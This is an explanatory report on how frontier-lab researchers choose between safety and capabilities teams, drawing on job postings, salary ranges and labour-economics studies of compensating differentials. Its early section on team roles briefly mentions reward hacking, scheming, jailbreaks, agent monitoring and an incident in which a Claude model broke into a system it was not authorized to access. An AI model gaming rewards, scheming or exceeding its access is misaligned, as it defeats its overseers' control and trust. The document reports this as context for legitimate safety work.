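# How researchers at frontier AI labs choose between safety and capabilities teams

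## What do safety and capabilities teams do, and how do researchers end up on one?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their researchers do two broad kinds of work. Capabilities work aims to make models do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Safety work aims to make models less likely to cause harm, whether because a model does something its makers didn't want or because a person uses it to do damage.

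Safety and capabilities work require much the same skills, mostly running experiments on large neural networks and writing the code to support them. The labs also advertise similar salaries for both. So when a researcher could join either kind of team, their choice may reveal what matters to them besides money: access to compute (the specialised chips that experiments run on), status, chances of promotion, the backing of the company's leaders, or a moral view about AI. Outsiders have trouble checking this reasoning because labs publish little about their staff. Most of the evidence comes from job postings, journalism, court testimony and statements by former employees.

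The reasoning also rests on two assumptions that are only partly true: that safety and capabilities teams are distinct, and that researchers choose between them.

### What the teams do

The labs' team pages and job postings are the main evidence on what each team does. Companies write them to attract recruits, so they are fairly reliable about a team's responsibilities but less reliable about its members' daily work.

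Capabilities teams mostly correspond to the stages of building a model, the first of which is pretraining. In this stage, the model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of data, largely text and code, which takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Researchers on a pretraining team choose which data to include or filter out, design the network, and run small trials that help them guess whether an idea will still work at full scale. Pretraining produces a "base model", which contains a lot of knowledge but is poor at following instructions.

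Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team produced o1 and o3, early models that reason at length before they answer. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* posting, OpenAI looks for people who iterate quickly, like simple experiments in tightly controlled settings, and are comfortable debugging a large codebase. A typical week probably involves starting training runs, reading the results, finding bugs that affected them, and running the experiments again.

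Alignment is the part of safety work aimed at making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. The daily work is a lot like post-training. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role involves training models with reinforcement learning and building tests for failures such as "reward hacking", where a model gets a high score without doing the task, and "scheming", where it covertly works against its instructions. Methods that succeed go into the models OpenAI ships. In one recent project, researchers trained models to add a confession after an answer, reporting where the answer fell short.

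A neighbouring group builds systems that monitor AI agents and let a human intervene. It recruits through OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* posting, and its projects typically run three to six months. OpenAI already does some of this monitoring routinely. It described one system in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety. A reasoning model reads the full record of each internal coding agent's session and raises an alert when an action seems to go against what the user wanted.

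Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model's neural network. For years, Anthropic's team pursued a complete account of a model's mechanisms by breaking the network into components and working out how they fit together. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now prefers work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of this work investigates incidents, such as working out what a Claude model was "thinking" when it broke into a system it wasn't authorized to access. Some of it is monitoring, which is increasingly needed because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading the written reasoning catches less.

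Risk evaluation teams try to establish how dangerous a model is. Anthropic has a group for this, and its page, *Frontier Red Team*, describes stress-testing models to find the full extent of their abilities, with attention to cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. ("Red-teaming" means playing the attacker.) OpenAI's counterpart is called Preparedness.

Safeguards teams deal with misuse of models after they are released to the public. Anthropic launched a Safeguards Research Team in February 2025, according to its *Alignment Science Blog* archive. That month, its researchers also published a set of filters against "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get a model past its restrictions. Expert attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. Some people in this area are not machine-learning researchers. By July 2026 Anthropic was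 also recruiting analysts in nuclear, chemical and biological harm, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026).

### Where the boundary blurs

OpenAI lists its reinforcement-learning posting under "RL Capabilities" but tells applicants there that they will "advance the frontier of AI alignment and capabilities". Its Pretraining Safety team belongs to Safety Systems, the division responsible for safe deployment, yet the team's goal, according to the *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* posting, is to build "safer, more capable base models". New hires would use a pretraining researcher's methods partly for safety, by curating training data, designing architectures and adding safety-oriented loss functions (measures of error that training reduces).

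Safety and capabilities work overlap technically, though the impression of overlap surely also comes partly from recruiting language, since every lab would like to look as if it does both at once. A model that follows instructions faithfully and doesn't make things up is better aligned and also a better product, and OpenAI asks its oversight applicants to see "safety and usefulness as coupled goals". At Anthropic, the alignment team trains Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and develops the assistant's persona, which is research very close to the product. The team's early work included a 2022 paper on training an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has since become a standard step in making commercial chatbots.

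Risk evaluation also serves both safety and capabilities. To learn whether a model can break into computer systems, evaluators have to get its best hacking performance, and that information would be useful to a capabilities team too. In April 2026, Anthropic's alignment researchers reported that autonomous AI agents had outperformed human researchers on an open alignment problem. This is good news for alignment if the agents keep working on alignment, but it also shows that AI can do AI research.

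The distinction is still meaningful. A researcher who makes pretraining cheaper is doing capabilities work by any definition, and a researcher who looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity is doing safety work. But a large share of the work is harder to classify because it falls where alignment, post-training and evaluation overlap. Someone who joins an alignment team may care a great deal about AI risk, or may just like reinforcement learning and have found an interesting opening. The team's name is therefore weaker evidence of a person's motives than it looks.

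Labs also differ in how much they emphasize team boundaries. In a residency posting from 2024 or earlier, Anthropic described itself as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". A researcher there could presumably have moved between safety and capabilities problems with little formality.

### Routes onto a team

The most visible route is to apply for a named role. OpenAI attaches each research posting to a particular team, so applicants know whether they are applying for safety or capabilities work, as far as the two can be separated. The requirements overlap heavily. Both alignment postings list experience with reinforcement learning or post-training as a plus, and the reinforcement-learning team wants the same experience, so one person could plausibly apply to all three. The researcher's own preference counts most on this route, though only among the teams that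 make an offer. As Epoch AI points out in its analysis of lab job pages, postings show the roles a company is trying to fill and not its current staff, so they are a poor guide to who already works where.

In team matching, the company first decides that it wants to hire the person, and the two sides settle on a team after the offer. The candidate usually has some say, but the company decides which teams are available. Large technology firms have long hired engineers this way. Frontier labs don't publicly document how often they do this for researchers, or what happens when a candidate's favourite team has no room.

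Internal transfers would be the most informative route for studying motives. A researcher who has spent two years at a lab knows which teams get the chips and whom the leadership listens to, and a move in either direction would reflect that knowledge. But labs do not publish how many people move, or in which direction.

Reassignment leaves researchers the least choice. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI smarter than humans. When the company dissolved the team in May 2024, the remaining members could move elsewhere in the company or leave. A researcher's work can also change without a move to another team. Someone who joined Anthropic's interpretability group for the long-term project of fully explaining neural networks now belongs to a group with nearer-term goals. They may well agree with the change, for which Lindsey gives substantial reasons, but they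 didn't choose it when they joined the team.

Entry programmes are the best-documented route, at least at Anthropic. The company announced the Anthropic Fellows Program in December 2024 as a pilot with places for 10 to 15 fellows over six months, and it now runs for four months at a time. According to Anthropic's latest call for applications, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for compute, or about $60,000 over the fellowship. They also get $3,850 a week to live on, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, which comes to a little over $65,000.

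Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and the fellows pick one and shape it with the mentor. Fellows also choose a track when they apply, and the range of tracks has drifted from the programme's original purpose. For the cohort starting in January 2027, the tracks listed by the careers office of USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, include AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Most labs would count the systems and reinforcement-learning tracks as capabilities work. A related scheme, advertised in Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting, recruits philosophers, lawyers and economists for four months to test and improve Claude's abilities in their fields. Safety appears in that posting mainly as one of the hard questions Claude might help with.

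In autumn 2026 the company opened a more senior version, the Anthropic Residency, for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers who want to move into AI safety. They don't need to know any machine learning. Anthropic lists placements of six weeks, three months or six months, with pay at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, so a six-week resident would earn roughly $40,000 to $58,000. Residents also get a "dedicated compute budget" of unspecified size.

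Residents have somewhat less say over their work than fellows seem to. Anthropic's researchers outline the problems, and the company matches each resident to a problem and a mentor, considering the resident's interests and background. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a repost of the listing for the London version, again includes machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning among the research areas, alongside alignment and security. A physicist who joins to work on safety could therefore, in principle, spend the placement making AI faster. Anthropic would probably answer that a safety-minded lab needs good systems too, and much of the disagreement over working at such a lab is about whether that answer is convincing.

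### How much of the research is safety research?

Researchers can only join teams that have room for them, so the relative size of safety and capabilities teams affects where they end up. There are two kinds of public estimate of this relative size, and neither is good.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, up to the end of 2025. A language model, Gemini Flash 3, judged from each title how likely the item was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. The study then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time.

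The results differ from what the labs' reputations suggest. OpenAI's safety share has been rising, and Google DeepMind's has risen slightly, though much of Google DeepMind's output concerns applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's has fallen, a trend the author calls "very robust". The analysis plots these trends without giving percentages.

The author acknowledges the method's main weakness, which is that it counts a blog post at one company the same as an indexed paper at another. Anthropic's decline is particularly doubtful because the count seems to have missed the company's separate Alignment Science Blog, which has more than 30 entries for 2025 alone, not all of them on the main site. The author also says that Anthropic may simply have started talking more about its products.

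Even a perfect count of publications would be a poor measure of how staff are divided between safety and capabilities, because labs publish the two kinds of work at different rates. They keep methods that improve frontier models secret, but can often share safety results. Suppose a lab has 90 capabilities projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes nine of the capabilities projects and five of the safety projects. Safety would then make up 36% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. Google DeepMind also has a bias in the other direction, because it publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to frontier language models, which lowers the safety share.

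The other kind of estimate is a headcount. The Future of Life Institute asked the labs for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai reported "10+" people, all working on immediate product safety, and the published table has no answer from Google DeepMind. xAI did not return the survey, and the institute's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

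In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of how many people work on AI safety. Her figures, as relayed in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, are about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat also gives reported team sizes of around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson's counting method is undisclosed, and it is unclear whether "safety" includes policy staff or the people who moderate misuse.

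The 3.4% is a share of all 11,000 employees, including salespeople, lawyers and product engineers, who were never choosing between an alignment team and a pretraining team. The safety share among researchers alone must be higher, perhaps several times higher, but it is very likely still a minority. This matters when interpreting any individual's choice, because if most research openings are on capabilities teams, a researcher with no preference will usually end up on one.

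## What can a choice between two similarly paid teams reveal?

A researcher who turns down one of two offers reveals more about what they want than one who joins a capabilities team because it had the only opening. Economists interpret a choice between offers by looking at how much pay the person gave up, and they treat that sum as a measure of what everything else about the job is worth to them.

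### Putting a dollar value on a job

Economists call everything about a job other than pay its nonpecuniary factors. For a researcher at a frontier lab, these probably include compute, status, promotion prospects, the backing of the company's leaders, interest in the work and moral conviction. If each has a money value, then what a job is worth to one particular researcher is a sum:

value of the job = pay + compute + status + promotion + leadership support + interest + conviction

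Every term is in dollars a year, and only the differences between the two jobs affect the choice. If a researcher would accept $60,000 less pay to have a capabilities team's compute instead of a safety team's, the safety job's compute term is $60,000 lower. A term can also be negative. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous would give conviction a negative value for a pretraining job.

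Suppose a lab offers a researcher a safety job at $425,000 and a capabilities job at $500,000, and the researcher takes the safety job. They have given up $75,000 a year, so they must value the non-salary parts of the safety job at least $75,000 a year more than those of the capabilities job. The difference could be far larger, and to find an upper limit we'd need to know what safety salary they would refuse. If they would have turned the safety job down at $380,000, the difference is between $75,000 and $120,000 a year.

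Suppose both jobs pay $500,000 and a researcher takes the safety job. Equal pay rules out salary as the reason, so the choice shows that the researcher prefers the safety job. It doesn't show how strongly, because the researcher would make the same choice whether that preference was worth $500 a year or $500,000. Measuring its strength would require a difference in pay.

Neither version of the example shows which factor mattered. Here are two invented researchers, with the value each one puts on the safety job compared with the capabilities job:

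| Factor | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | −$80,000 | −$10,000 |
| Status | −$20,000 | +$10,000 |
| Promotion | −$30,000 | $0 |
| Leadership support | −$10,000 | +$15,000 |
| Interest | +$15,000 | +$75,000 |
| Conviction | +$215,000 | $0 |
| Total | +$90,000 | +$90,000 |

Both would give up $75,000 to take the safety job, and an outsider would probably credit both with concern about AI risk. Then the lab cuts the safety team's compute. This costs A, whose experiments need a lot of it, the equivalent of another $40,000, and costs B only $5,000. A's total drops to $50,000, so A, the one with the moral conviction, moves to the capabilities team while B stays.

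### What a pay gap measures

A compensating differential is the extra pay that makes a less attractive job as acceptable as a more attractive one. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who noticed that public hangmen earned more because their work was unpleasant. The labour economist Sherwin Rosen gave it its modern form and called it equalizing differences. In a 1986 chapter, reviewed in Healthcare Economist's *Do more capable workers get better working conditions?* (2012), Rosen defined these as the wage differences "required to equalize the total monetary and nonmonetary advantages or disadvantages" of different kinds of work.

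Rosen treated workers as selling their labour and buying the conditions that come with the job. Williams (2015), in *Equalizing wage differentials*, lecture notes for an economics course at MIT, sets out Rosen's simplest case, in which workers are equally productive and jobs are either clean or dirty. Each worker has their own Z, the extra pay that would make the dirty job exactly as good as the clean one. The market offers everyone the same pay gap, so workers whose Z is below the gap take dirty jobs and the others take clean ones. Each firm compares the gap with what it would cost to clean up its workplace. The gap then moves until the number of people willing to do dirty work equals the number of dirty jobs.

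The pay gap therefore measures only the preference of the marginal worker, who is barely willing to switch. Everyone else in the dirty jobs would have accepted a smaller premium. Williams also covers the case where Z is normally distributed, which makes it possible to calculate how much smaller the premium could have been.

We can apply this to a lab by letting Z be the extra pay a researcher would need to choose safety work. A negative Z means they would choose it even for less pay. Suppose Z averages $50,000 among a lab's researchers, with a standard deviation of $100,000, so the typical researcher prefers capabilities work. At equal pay, about 31% would choose safety, and on average those people would have accepted about $64,000 less. At a second lab, Z averages $5,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000. Again about 31% choose safety at equal pay, but on average they would have accepted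 only about $6,400 less. The two labs have the same salaries and the same split between teams, but preferences at the first are ten times as strong.

### Stern's study of biologists

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) is the model for measuring such preferences in researchers. Stern, an economist, asked whether biologists accept lower salaries from employers who let them work like academic scientists, for instance by publishing their findings.

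Pay comparisons have a poor record as a way to measure how much people value a job condition, such as permission to publish. *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) found in US survey data that people with formal arrangements to work from home earned about 10% more than comparable workers, although the theory predicts they'd earn less. The usual explanation is that people with scarce skills can get both high pay and pleasant conditions, and surveys don't record enough about skill to correct for this.

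Stern's solution was to compare several offers made to the same person. For example, a biologist might have offers of $80,000 from a firm that allows publishing and $95,000 from one that doesn't, while a more accomplished biologist has offers of $110,000 and $125,000, respectively. The first takes the $95,000 job and the second takes the $110,000 job. If we look only at the jobs they accepted, publishing seems to come with $15,000 more pay, even though each biologist's offer from the firm that allows publishing was $15,000 lower than their other offer.

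*Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), another set of notes from the same course, describes Stern's data. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term job. The main sample was only 164 offers, made to 66 people who each had more than one. For each offer, he recorded the starting salary, whether the employer permitted publishing, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral research there.

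When Stern compared offers without accounting for who received them, employers with a scientific orientation appeared to pay slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When he compared the offers each person received, these employers paid less. Williams puts the discount at about 20%, though the underlying estimate of −0.19 on a logarithmic scale works out at 17%. The result held when Stern dropped academic jobs from the sample, so low university pay doesn't fully explain it. The offers people accepted also looked much like the ones they rejected, which makes it less likely that employers made the low offers half-heartedly.

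Even a discount measured this carefully could understate scientists' taste for science. Stern allowed for the possibility that a science-friendly firm gets more out of its researchers and shares some of the gain with them as higher pay. The discount he measured is therefore their taste for science minus their share of that gain. Compute at an AI lab raises the same problem. If a well-supplied team produces more and the lab rewards its members for it, the team may both pay better and be more attractive, and salary data would then not show how much researchers value the chips.

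Williams also points out that a young biologist may accept less money now because a list of publications will bring better offers later, and not because of a "taste" for publishing. This caveat applies to AI labs because they publish safety work more freely, so permission to publish, which Stern put a price on, may be one of the differences between safety and capabilities teams. A researcher could choose alignment work to build a public record and have no particular view about AI risk.

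### What later studies changed

Stern estimated an average discount, and later studies showed how much individuals differ. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at industrial firms that differed only in their publishing rules. The answers showed how much salary publishing was worth to each scientist, which Stern's method could not do. These values varied widely, and some scientists even seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

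Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, extended the work to more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any salary. But over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. An earlier version of the paper (Sauermann and Roach, 2011) reported that people who wanted industry careers cared particularly little about publishing, so firms that allow it may not be able to pay many of their applicants any less.

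Sauermann and Roach found that scientists who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also wanted higher salaries than their peers even when the job let them publish. So a lab that offers talented people a mission they care about may be able to hire them for less than it otherwise could, but it should still expect to pay them well.

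The reasons people gave for wanting to publish, such as advancing science or moving to a higher-paying job, predicted the premium they asked for. Sauermann and Roach suggest that these reasons matter to employers in the long run, because someone who accepts less pay to build a reputation may later want more money or leave. Likewise, a lab can presumably keep paying safety researchers less for longer if they accept it because they believe in the work than if they are mostly building up a CV.

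These findings come from surveys that asked students about hypothetical jobs, while Stern's come from real offers to very few people. Neither kind of evidence is strong alone, but both indicate that some scientists will give up substantial pay for nonfinancial factors. The surveys also indicate that many others won't.

Balsmeier and Pellens (2016), in *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, found a 28% pay gap between scientists in universities and those in industry, who earned more. The gap shrank to 13% after they accounted for scientists' personal characteristics and the fact that scientists choose their own sector. More than half of the gap therefore came from differences between the people. If safety and capabilities researchers turn out to earn different amounts, such differences will probably explain some of that gap too.

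### What goes wrong inside a lab

Stern's biologists chose among offers they had, but most people on a capabilities team may never have had a safety offer to turn down, because the lab decides how many safety places there are. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets met a similar problem when they tried, in a 1945 book, to explain why American doctors earned about 32% more than dentists. Part of the gap might have been a compensating differential, for example for longer training. But four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools, and Friedman and Kuznets concluded that the main cause was the medical profession's deliberate limit on entry, which meant that working as a dentist was weak evidence of having preferred dentistry.

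Suppose the invented lab above, where 31 of every 100 researchers would choose safety at equal pay, has only 10 safety places for every 100 researchers. In Rosen's market, safety pay would fall until just 10 people still wanted the work, which would take a gap of about $78,000. A lab that keeps salaries equal has to choose among the 31 in some other way, and ends up with 90 people on capabilities, 21 of whom would rather be doing safety work. Anyone who inferred preferences from team membership would conclude that 90% of researchers preferred capabilities, when the true figure is 69%. If the lab chose the 10 for their technical skill, they needn't be the most committed of the 31.

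Researchers also differ in what they're good at. Rosen (1996), in *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, describes workers sorting into jobs by both taste and comparative advantage, meaning what they do well relative to other people. Someone who is unusually good at finding faults in training runs across thousands of chips will probably rise faster on a pretraining team, whatever they think about AI risk. Stern's method of comparing offers made to the same person removes the effect of any ability that every employer values equally, but not of a skill that is worth more on one team than on another. A researcher may also be good at interpretability because they worried about AI as a student and spent years learning it, in which case their conviction did influence the choice, through the skills it led them to build.

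Researchers choosing between teams at a lab have already chosen to work there and been hired, so they have been selected for their research record and their willingness to work at such a firm. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, a study of 150,000 computer scientists, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm in the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

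This earlier sorting can distort the picture in either direction. Researchers who object most strongly to building frontier models may never apply, just as the scientists who cared most about publishing tended to avoid industry. That would leave people with milder views to choose between the teams. On the other hand, someone may pick a lab because they trust it to be careful, perhaps giving up a better offer elsewhere, and then happily work on pretraining there. Their conviction influenced the choice of lab, and a comparison of teams would miss it. (People who resign publicly are a selected group as well, with biases of their own.)

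Compute is the hardest factor to isolate because it can attract a researcher for two reasons. More chips let a researcher run more experiments, which leads to better results and so to promotion. The number of chips is also a sign of how much the company's leaders care about a team. A researcher who leaves a team with little compute might want to get more done or might be tired of feeling unimportant, and may not know which. The formula at the start of this section adds the factors together, so if a researcher wants compute mainly because it leads to promotion, including both terms in full counts the same benefit twice. Observing more people's choices wouldn't help much if the teams with the most chips always have the most status too.

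Finally, Rosen's theory assumes that workers know what each job is like. A new recruit knows the salary and the team's description but may have heard only rumours about its compute, so their choice reflects what they believed about the teams at the time.

### A design that could separate the factors

Surveys of what people in computing want from a job usually ask them to rate or rank a list of factors. CSET's *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, an older survey of people with AI doctorates by a Georgetown University research centre, found that between 64% and 70% considered each of growth opportunities, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research extremely important. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States ranked six considerations, including pay and ethical concerns. Most put pay near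 the top, and its average rank was 2.31. Such answers put the factors in a rough order but don't show how much of one people would give up for another. A student who ranks pay above ethics might still give up $30,000 to avoid a company they find repugnant.

A choice experiment can estimate how much pay people would give up for a particular feature of a job. Mas and Pallais built one into the hiring process for a national call centre, advertising the jobs in 68 US metropolitan areas. During the application, about 7,000 people chose between two job descriptions. One was a standard Monday-to-Friday office job. The other differed in one feature, such as the option to work from home, and the experimenters set the difference in hourly pay at random, from $0 to $5. They told applicants that the choice would not affect hiring.

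Because the pay difference was random, it was unrelated to applicants' ability, unlike the differences in ordinary salary comparisons. It also shows how preferences vary among applicants. If 30% still pick the home-working job when it pays $2 an hour less, then about 30% value working from home at more than $2 an hour. On average, applicants would give up 8% of their wages for the option to work from home, and 20% to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at a week's notice. Averages were again misleading in places, since most applicants put no value on flexible hours while a minority valued them highly.

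Mas and Pallais also checked whether applicants were paying attention. They showed some applicants two identical jobs, with a note saying that one was unavailable and to pick the other. About 13% picked the unavailable job. Since a careless person would pick correctly half the time, roughly a quarter of applicants can't have been reading closely, and Mas and Pallais adjusted their estimates for this. They then put similar questions to a nationally representative survey panel, with no job at stake, and got very similar answers. This suggests that hypothetical choices might also work for studying AI researchers, which is useful because frontier labs are unlikely to let economists experiment on their real job offers.

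An experiment could show AI researchers pairs of jobs at the same lab and level of seniority. Each description would state the pay, the compute per researcher, the team's recent promotions, its access to the chief executive, its publishing rules and the purpose of the work. The experimenters would vary each of these randomly and independently. If an extra $50,000 made people 10 percentage points more likely to choose a job, and doubling the compute made them 20 points more likely, then doubling the compute would be worth about $100,000 to a typical respondent.

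This design could also separate factors that always occur together in real labs. The experimenters could distinguish the practical use of compute from the esteem it signals by keeping the number of chips the same and varying the explanation. Some respondents would read that the lab divides chips equally among its researchers, and others that the leadership gave this team its chips after ranking the company's priorities. Any difference in their choices would show how much they value the esteem. The experimenters could also separate conviction from interest by giving both jobs the same daily tasks, such as reinforcement learning on coding problems, with one job meant to stop models cheating on tests and the other to raise their scores.

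There don't seem to be any published experiments of this kind on frontier-lab researchers, and one would be hard to run well. Mas and Pallais had between 608 and 694 applicants for each of their main comparisons, but the columnist Parmy Olson's rough count of safety staff at four leading labs was only 373. The study would therefore have to include doctoral students and academics, who may want different things from lab researchers. Respondents might also claim more concern about AI risk than they would act on. Anonymity would reduce that problem, but some people want to think well of themselves even when nobody else knows how they answered. And a researcher who knows the labs may not believe that a safety team could have more compute than the pretraining team, and may answer with the real safety team in mind.

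## Is pay really similar across the teams?

The best public evidence of what each team pays is the salary range in its job postings, which California has required employers with 15 or more staff to publish since 2023. The range covers only the base salary a company expects to pay a new hire. It leaves out bonuses and equity (company shares or options), which are often worth more than the salary at a frontier lab.

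Labs also revise their salary ranges every few months. A safety posting from January and a capabilities posting from June may differ only because salaries rose in between, so a fair comparison uses jobs that a lab advertised at about the same time.

### OpenAI

In April 2026, OpenAI posted a capabilities research job and a safety research job five days apart, both paying $295,000 to $445,000. The capabilities job, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026), is on the team that does the final training of the models behind ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The safety job, *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), involves demonstrating how a misaligned model could do harm and testing the safeguards against it. OpenAI gave its Pretraining Safety role the same range in June, and the reinforcement-learning role described earlier still had it in late November.

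The table compares jobs that OpenAI was advertising in the same month of 2026.

| Month | Safety work | Capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| April | Misalignment Research: $295K–$445K | Agent Post-Training: $295K–$445K |
| May | Alignment Oversight: $250K–$445K | Context: $250K–$380K; Data Understanding: $445K–$555K |
| October | Recursive Self-Improvement Safety: $380K–$500K | Personal AGI: $380K–$500K |
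| November | Alignment: $295K–$500K | RL/Reasoning: $295K–$445K; Training: $300K–$600K |

Pay matched exactly in April and October, but in May and November the safety job's pay fell between that of two capabilities jobs. In May, the maximum pay in OpenAI's *Researcher, Context* (2026), a post-training role, was $65,000 below the maximum for Alignment Oversight. The range in OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026), a role preparing pretraining data, started at $445,000, which was the maximum for Alignment Oversight. In November, the best-paid job was OpenAI's *Researcher, Training*, on the team that designs the architecture of the flagship models. The midpoint of its range was $450,000, 13% above the $397,500 midpoint in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*.

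Sometimes the safety version of a job pays more. In August OpenAI was hiring for a team that builds AI systems to speed up and eventually conduct its research. The job, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, had a pay range of $295,000 to $445,000. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems.) In October OpenAI was hiring people to prepare for the dangers of RSI, and that job, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, had a range of $380,000 to $500,000.

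The safety midpoint is 19% higher, though some of the difference may come from a general rise in pay over the autumn, since OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)* also had the higher range. Rare safety expertise doesn't seem to explain the difference, because OpenAI offered the same $380,000 to $500,000 for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and told applicants they didn't need safety experience.

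Seniority affects pay more than the type of work does. In February 2026, OpenAI advertised an entry-level job, *Research Scientist, PhD*, at $250,000 to $380,000. In June, it advertised *Technical Lead, Safety Research* at $460,000 to $555,000 and asked for at least four years of experience in AI safety. The midpoint of the lead's range is 61% higher.

Matching pay ranges can also hide a gap when the jobs differ in seniority. For the Misalignment Research job, OpenAI wanted a "Senior Researcher" with at least four years of experience in red-teaming, security research or a similar field, but it set no minimum for Agent Post-Training. If its misalignment hires are typically more experienced, OpenAI pays slightly less for the same experience on the safety side, even though the ranges are identical.

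### Google DeepMind

Google comes closest to a single pay scale. It tells applicants that "role, level, and location" determine its ranges, and in its research postings level seems to matter most. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) listed a base range of $174,000 to $253,000, and in July its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) listed the same range. A general research scientist job at Google had a range of $174,000 to $252,000. One level down, the listing *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness* had a range of $147,000 to $211,000, the same as a DeepMind research job that called for experience in areas like multimodal generation and reasoning.

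Comparing pay across teams can easily mislead if job levels are ignored. Google DeepMind's *Staff Research Engineer and Scientist, Gemini Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) offered $207,000 to $301,000, while its *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* offered $262,000 to $365,000. The midpoint for the safety job is 23% higher, but senior staff is one level above staff, so the difference isn't evidence of how Google values safety.

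Google's base salaries are far lower than OpenAI's, but its researchers don't necessarily earn far less in total. The senior staff job comes with a target bonus of 25%, or roughly $65,000 to $91,000, plus shares. Google could still pay its teams differently through shares and individual awards, and the difference wouldn't appear in a job posting.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's pay ranges for alignment science and reinforcement learning were fairly close at the start of 2026. On 9 January, it was offering $315,000 to $340,000 for alignment science and $280,000 to $425,000 for reinforcement learning. The midpoint for reinforcement learning was about 8% higher, though some hires there could have earned less than any alignment hire. Pretraining paid more, with a range of $340,000 to $425,000 for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* role. That range started where the alignment range ended,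 and its midpoint was 17% above alignment's.

But on 10 January, Anthropic was already advertising a much higher range, $500,000 to $850,000, in *Research Engineer, Universes*. The Universes team builds realistic environments in which AI agents practise long tasks. By March, Anthropic's main reinforcement-learning job, *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), had the same range. That month, the range in its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* was $350,000 to $500,000.

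The alignment range of $350,000 to $500,000 had a midpoint of $425,000. The reinforcement-learning range of $500,000 to $850,000 had a midpoint of $675,000, which is $250,000 (59%) higher. The ranges meet only at $500,000, so anyone who joins a reinforcement-learning team within the posted range earns at least as much as the best-paid new hire in alignment. In June, Anthropic listed the same ranges for *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026). The coding job still had its range in late August.

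Pretraining is a less clear case. In a job-board copy from early June, the salary range for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* had widened to $350,000–$850,000. That range starts at the same salary as alignment but goes $350,000 higher, and its midpoint is 41% above alignment's. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* had a range of $315,000–$560,000 in May, the same range Anthropic has advertised for interpretability research. So Anthropic's big pay premium is for reinforcement learning and the top end of pretraining, rather than for all capabilities work.

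### How much of the 59% is real?

The midpoints may differ because the two jobs attract people of different seniority. Suppose Anthropic paid every team on the same four-level scale: $350,000 to $425,000, $425,000 to $500,000, $500,000 to $650,000 and $650,000 to $850,000. If alignment hired new people only at the lower two levels and reinforcement learning only at the upper two, the postings would show the same pay ranges as they do now, but a researcher who switched teams without changing level would not get a raise.

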